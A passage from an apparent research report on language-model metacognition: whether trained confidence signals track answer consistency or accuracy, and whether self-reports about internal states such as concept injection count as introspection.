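Even a signal about the model's own answers may track something other than their accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without written reasoning. The target was the probability that the original model assigned to the right option, which Yax and colleagues call its accuracy on that question.

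They compared these predictions with output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option. For a question with M options and a distribution of answers with entropy H,

consistency = 1 − H / log M

This is 0 when every option is equally probable and 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option. It doesn't matter which option is right:

| Probabilities (right option first) | Accuracy | Consistency |
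|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics. This looks like a large gain in self-knowledge, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from a probe.

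On medical questions, the predictions Qwen3.5 9B had learned to make correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). When the model reliably picked the same wrong answer, as in the second row of the table, it often predicted that it would do well. Its predictions also never fell below 25%, which is chance with four options, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

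A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a model has nothing to go on except its own probabilities p_i, and that these are well calibrated, so that option i is right with probability p_i. The best prediction of its accuracy is then

expected accuracy = Σ_i p_i · p_i = Σ_i p_i²

This gives 0.94 for both the first and second rows of the table, and 0.25 for the last. With four options the sum can never be lower than 0.25, so a model that estimates its accuracy this way will never predict below-chance accuracy. Fleming and Daw's first-order model has a similar floor, at one half. A model trained to predict its accuracy will therefore track something close to consistency unless it has further information about which of its consistent answers are wrong.

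On arithmetic, Qwen3.5 9B seemed to have such information. Its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the held-out questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training questions included similar sums and harder multiplications. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency more closely again. Across individual questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

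Yax and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A model that tracks its consistency relies on how concentrated its own beliefs are, which it can do on any topic. A model that tracks its accuracy on familiar questions has learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Consistency tracking appeared early in training, and accuracy tracking came later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking survived and accuracy tracking mostly disappeared. The consistency predictions therefore don't simply copy the output probabilities, which the network computes only after its last layer.

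The study is limited because its models were small and training changed them so much that they could no longer answer the questions. The results therefore show what a model can learn rather than what it normally does. They also don't contradict the evidence of error detection in Gemma 3 27B, because the study's models made their predictions before answering, while Gemma rejected some of its own wrong answers after reading them back.

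A confidence signal that tracks only consistency can still score well on the usual measures of self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions consistently and gets 80 right, and answers another 100 inconsistently and gets 30 right. If its confidence is uniformly high for the first group and uniformly low for the second, AUROC is about 0.75. Within each group it is 0.5, so confidence doesn't distinguish the 20 consistent errors from the 80 correct answers. Asking the model again won't help either, since it will usually repeat the same answer. To find out whether a confidence signal tracks truth as well as consistency, researchers should compare right and wrong answers that are equally consistent.

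### Two conditions for introspection

A signal may track the model's own processing, and the model's reports may depend on it, yet some researchers would still not call this introspection. Singh and colleagues set two conditions, privileged access and a representation of the model's own states. Their argument has these steps:

1. A report is introspective only if it depends on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone would not allow.
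2. Every output of a network depends on its internal states, so dependence of this kind can't be enough.
3. The report must also come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".
4. A model can report on its states accurately without having any such representation.
5. Accurate reports are therefore not enough to establish introspection, even when nobody could have made them from the input alone.

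Hunger is a simple example of privileged access. Aoki and colleagues point out that you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. They contrast this with a model that reported the temperature setting it had just used to write a sentence. Later work found that the model's answer depended on the sentence's style. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

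Whether access is privileged depends on what the outside observer is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between products such as refrigerators on behalf of 100 invented people. The researchers gave each person random weights for five features, and the training examples showed only the choices. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated at about 0.5 with the ones that drove their choices. An observer could not have known the actual weights from a single conversation, but could have calculated them from enough choices, as the researchers did.

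A report must clearly do more than depend on internal states to count as introspection. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative does so from its activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues also discuss models that learned to predict their own behaviour better than another model could. Such a model might silently work out the answer it would give and then report its first letter. Another model couldn't easily copy this method, so the access is privileged, but nothing in the method represents the model's own states.

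Singh and colleagues explain what is missing by comparing networks with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A program written in a language that supports reflection can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The question is whether a transformer has anything like these descriptions.

Singh and colleagues call this second-order computation, but Fleming and Daw's second-order model requires only a signal about the choice that is partly separate from the one driving it. The post-answer signal in Gemma could be second-order in that sense without representing any state as Gemma's own.

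### A rule that reports any large activation

Singh and colleagues support the fourth step with a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. Concept injection usually makes activations longer, so the rule could detect injections reliably. It would also have privileged access, since nobody could tell from the prompt that an injection had taken place, even though it only compares a length with a number.

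Injections often produce long activations, but the rule can miss an injection that doesn't, and it can report one when an activation is long for another reason. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the threshold is a length of 10. An ordinary activation of (3, 4) has length 5, so the rule reports nothing. An injection of (0, 8) changes it to (3, 12), which has length 12.4, so the rule reports an alteration. An injection of (0, −8) gives (3, −4) instead, and the rule misses it because the length is still 5. If an unusual prompt produced an activation of (6, 9) with no injection, the length would be 10.8 and the rule would wrongly report an alteration.

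Several models made a similar mistake when they took a strange prompt for an injected thought. Singh and colleagues don't treat the ability to tell the two apart as proof of introspection, though, because a more elaborate rule could also pass that test.

### The functional reply

Someone who defines introspection or metacognition by what a state does can accept nearly all of this and still disagree about what follows from it. This report defines metacognitive states functionally in this way, and doesn't require them to represent the system's processing in some richer sense. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise also define their targets functionally, but they object that phrases such as "introspective awareness" suggest something stronger.

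There is a good argument for the functional view from human psychology. On Koriat's account, people judge what they know by cues such as familiarity, without inspecting their memories directly. These cues can mislead, as length misleads the imaginary rule, yet psychologists still treat the feeling of knowing as metacognition. If relying on a cue ruled out metacognition in models, it would rule out much of it in people too. Some philosophers go further and hold that people generally know their own minds by the same kind of inference they apply to others. Singh and colleagues argue only against the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states.

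They also say there is no reason to call a self-report introspective if an ordinary feature detector can explain it. This seems too strict, because a network has only ordinary parts, and any self-monitoring it has will consist of detectors that look much like the rest. Such a detector could still differ from the others in what it responds to and how the model uses its output.

Singh and colleagues themselves describe evidence of this kind. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should use it for more than one sentence of self-description, for example to hedge an answer or decide whether to give one. The state should also track the condition when the usual cue does not, as when an injection leaves the length unchanged.

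Someone who accepts the functional view could ask for the same evidence. The two sides would still disagree about the word, since Singh and colleagues think that even a model that passed such tests might lack a true representation of its own states, and philosophers don't agree on what makes one state a representation of another. For a confidence signal, the experiments would need to separate accuracy from the cues that misled the probes here, which were the wording of the prompt, the content of the text and the consistency of the answers. An experiment could ask a model the same question in several wordings, compare right and wrong answers that it holds equally firmly, and test whether the signal still differs between right and wrong answers and still affects what the model does.
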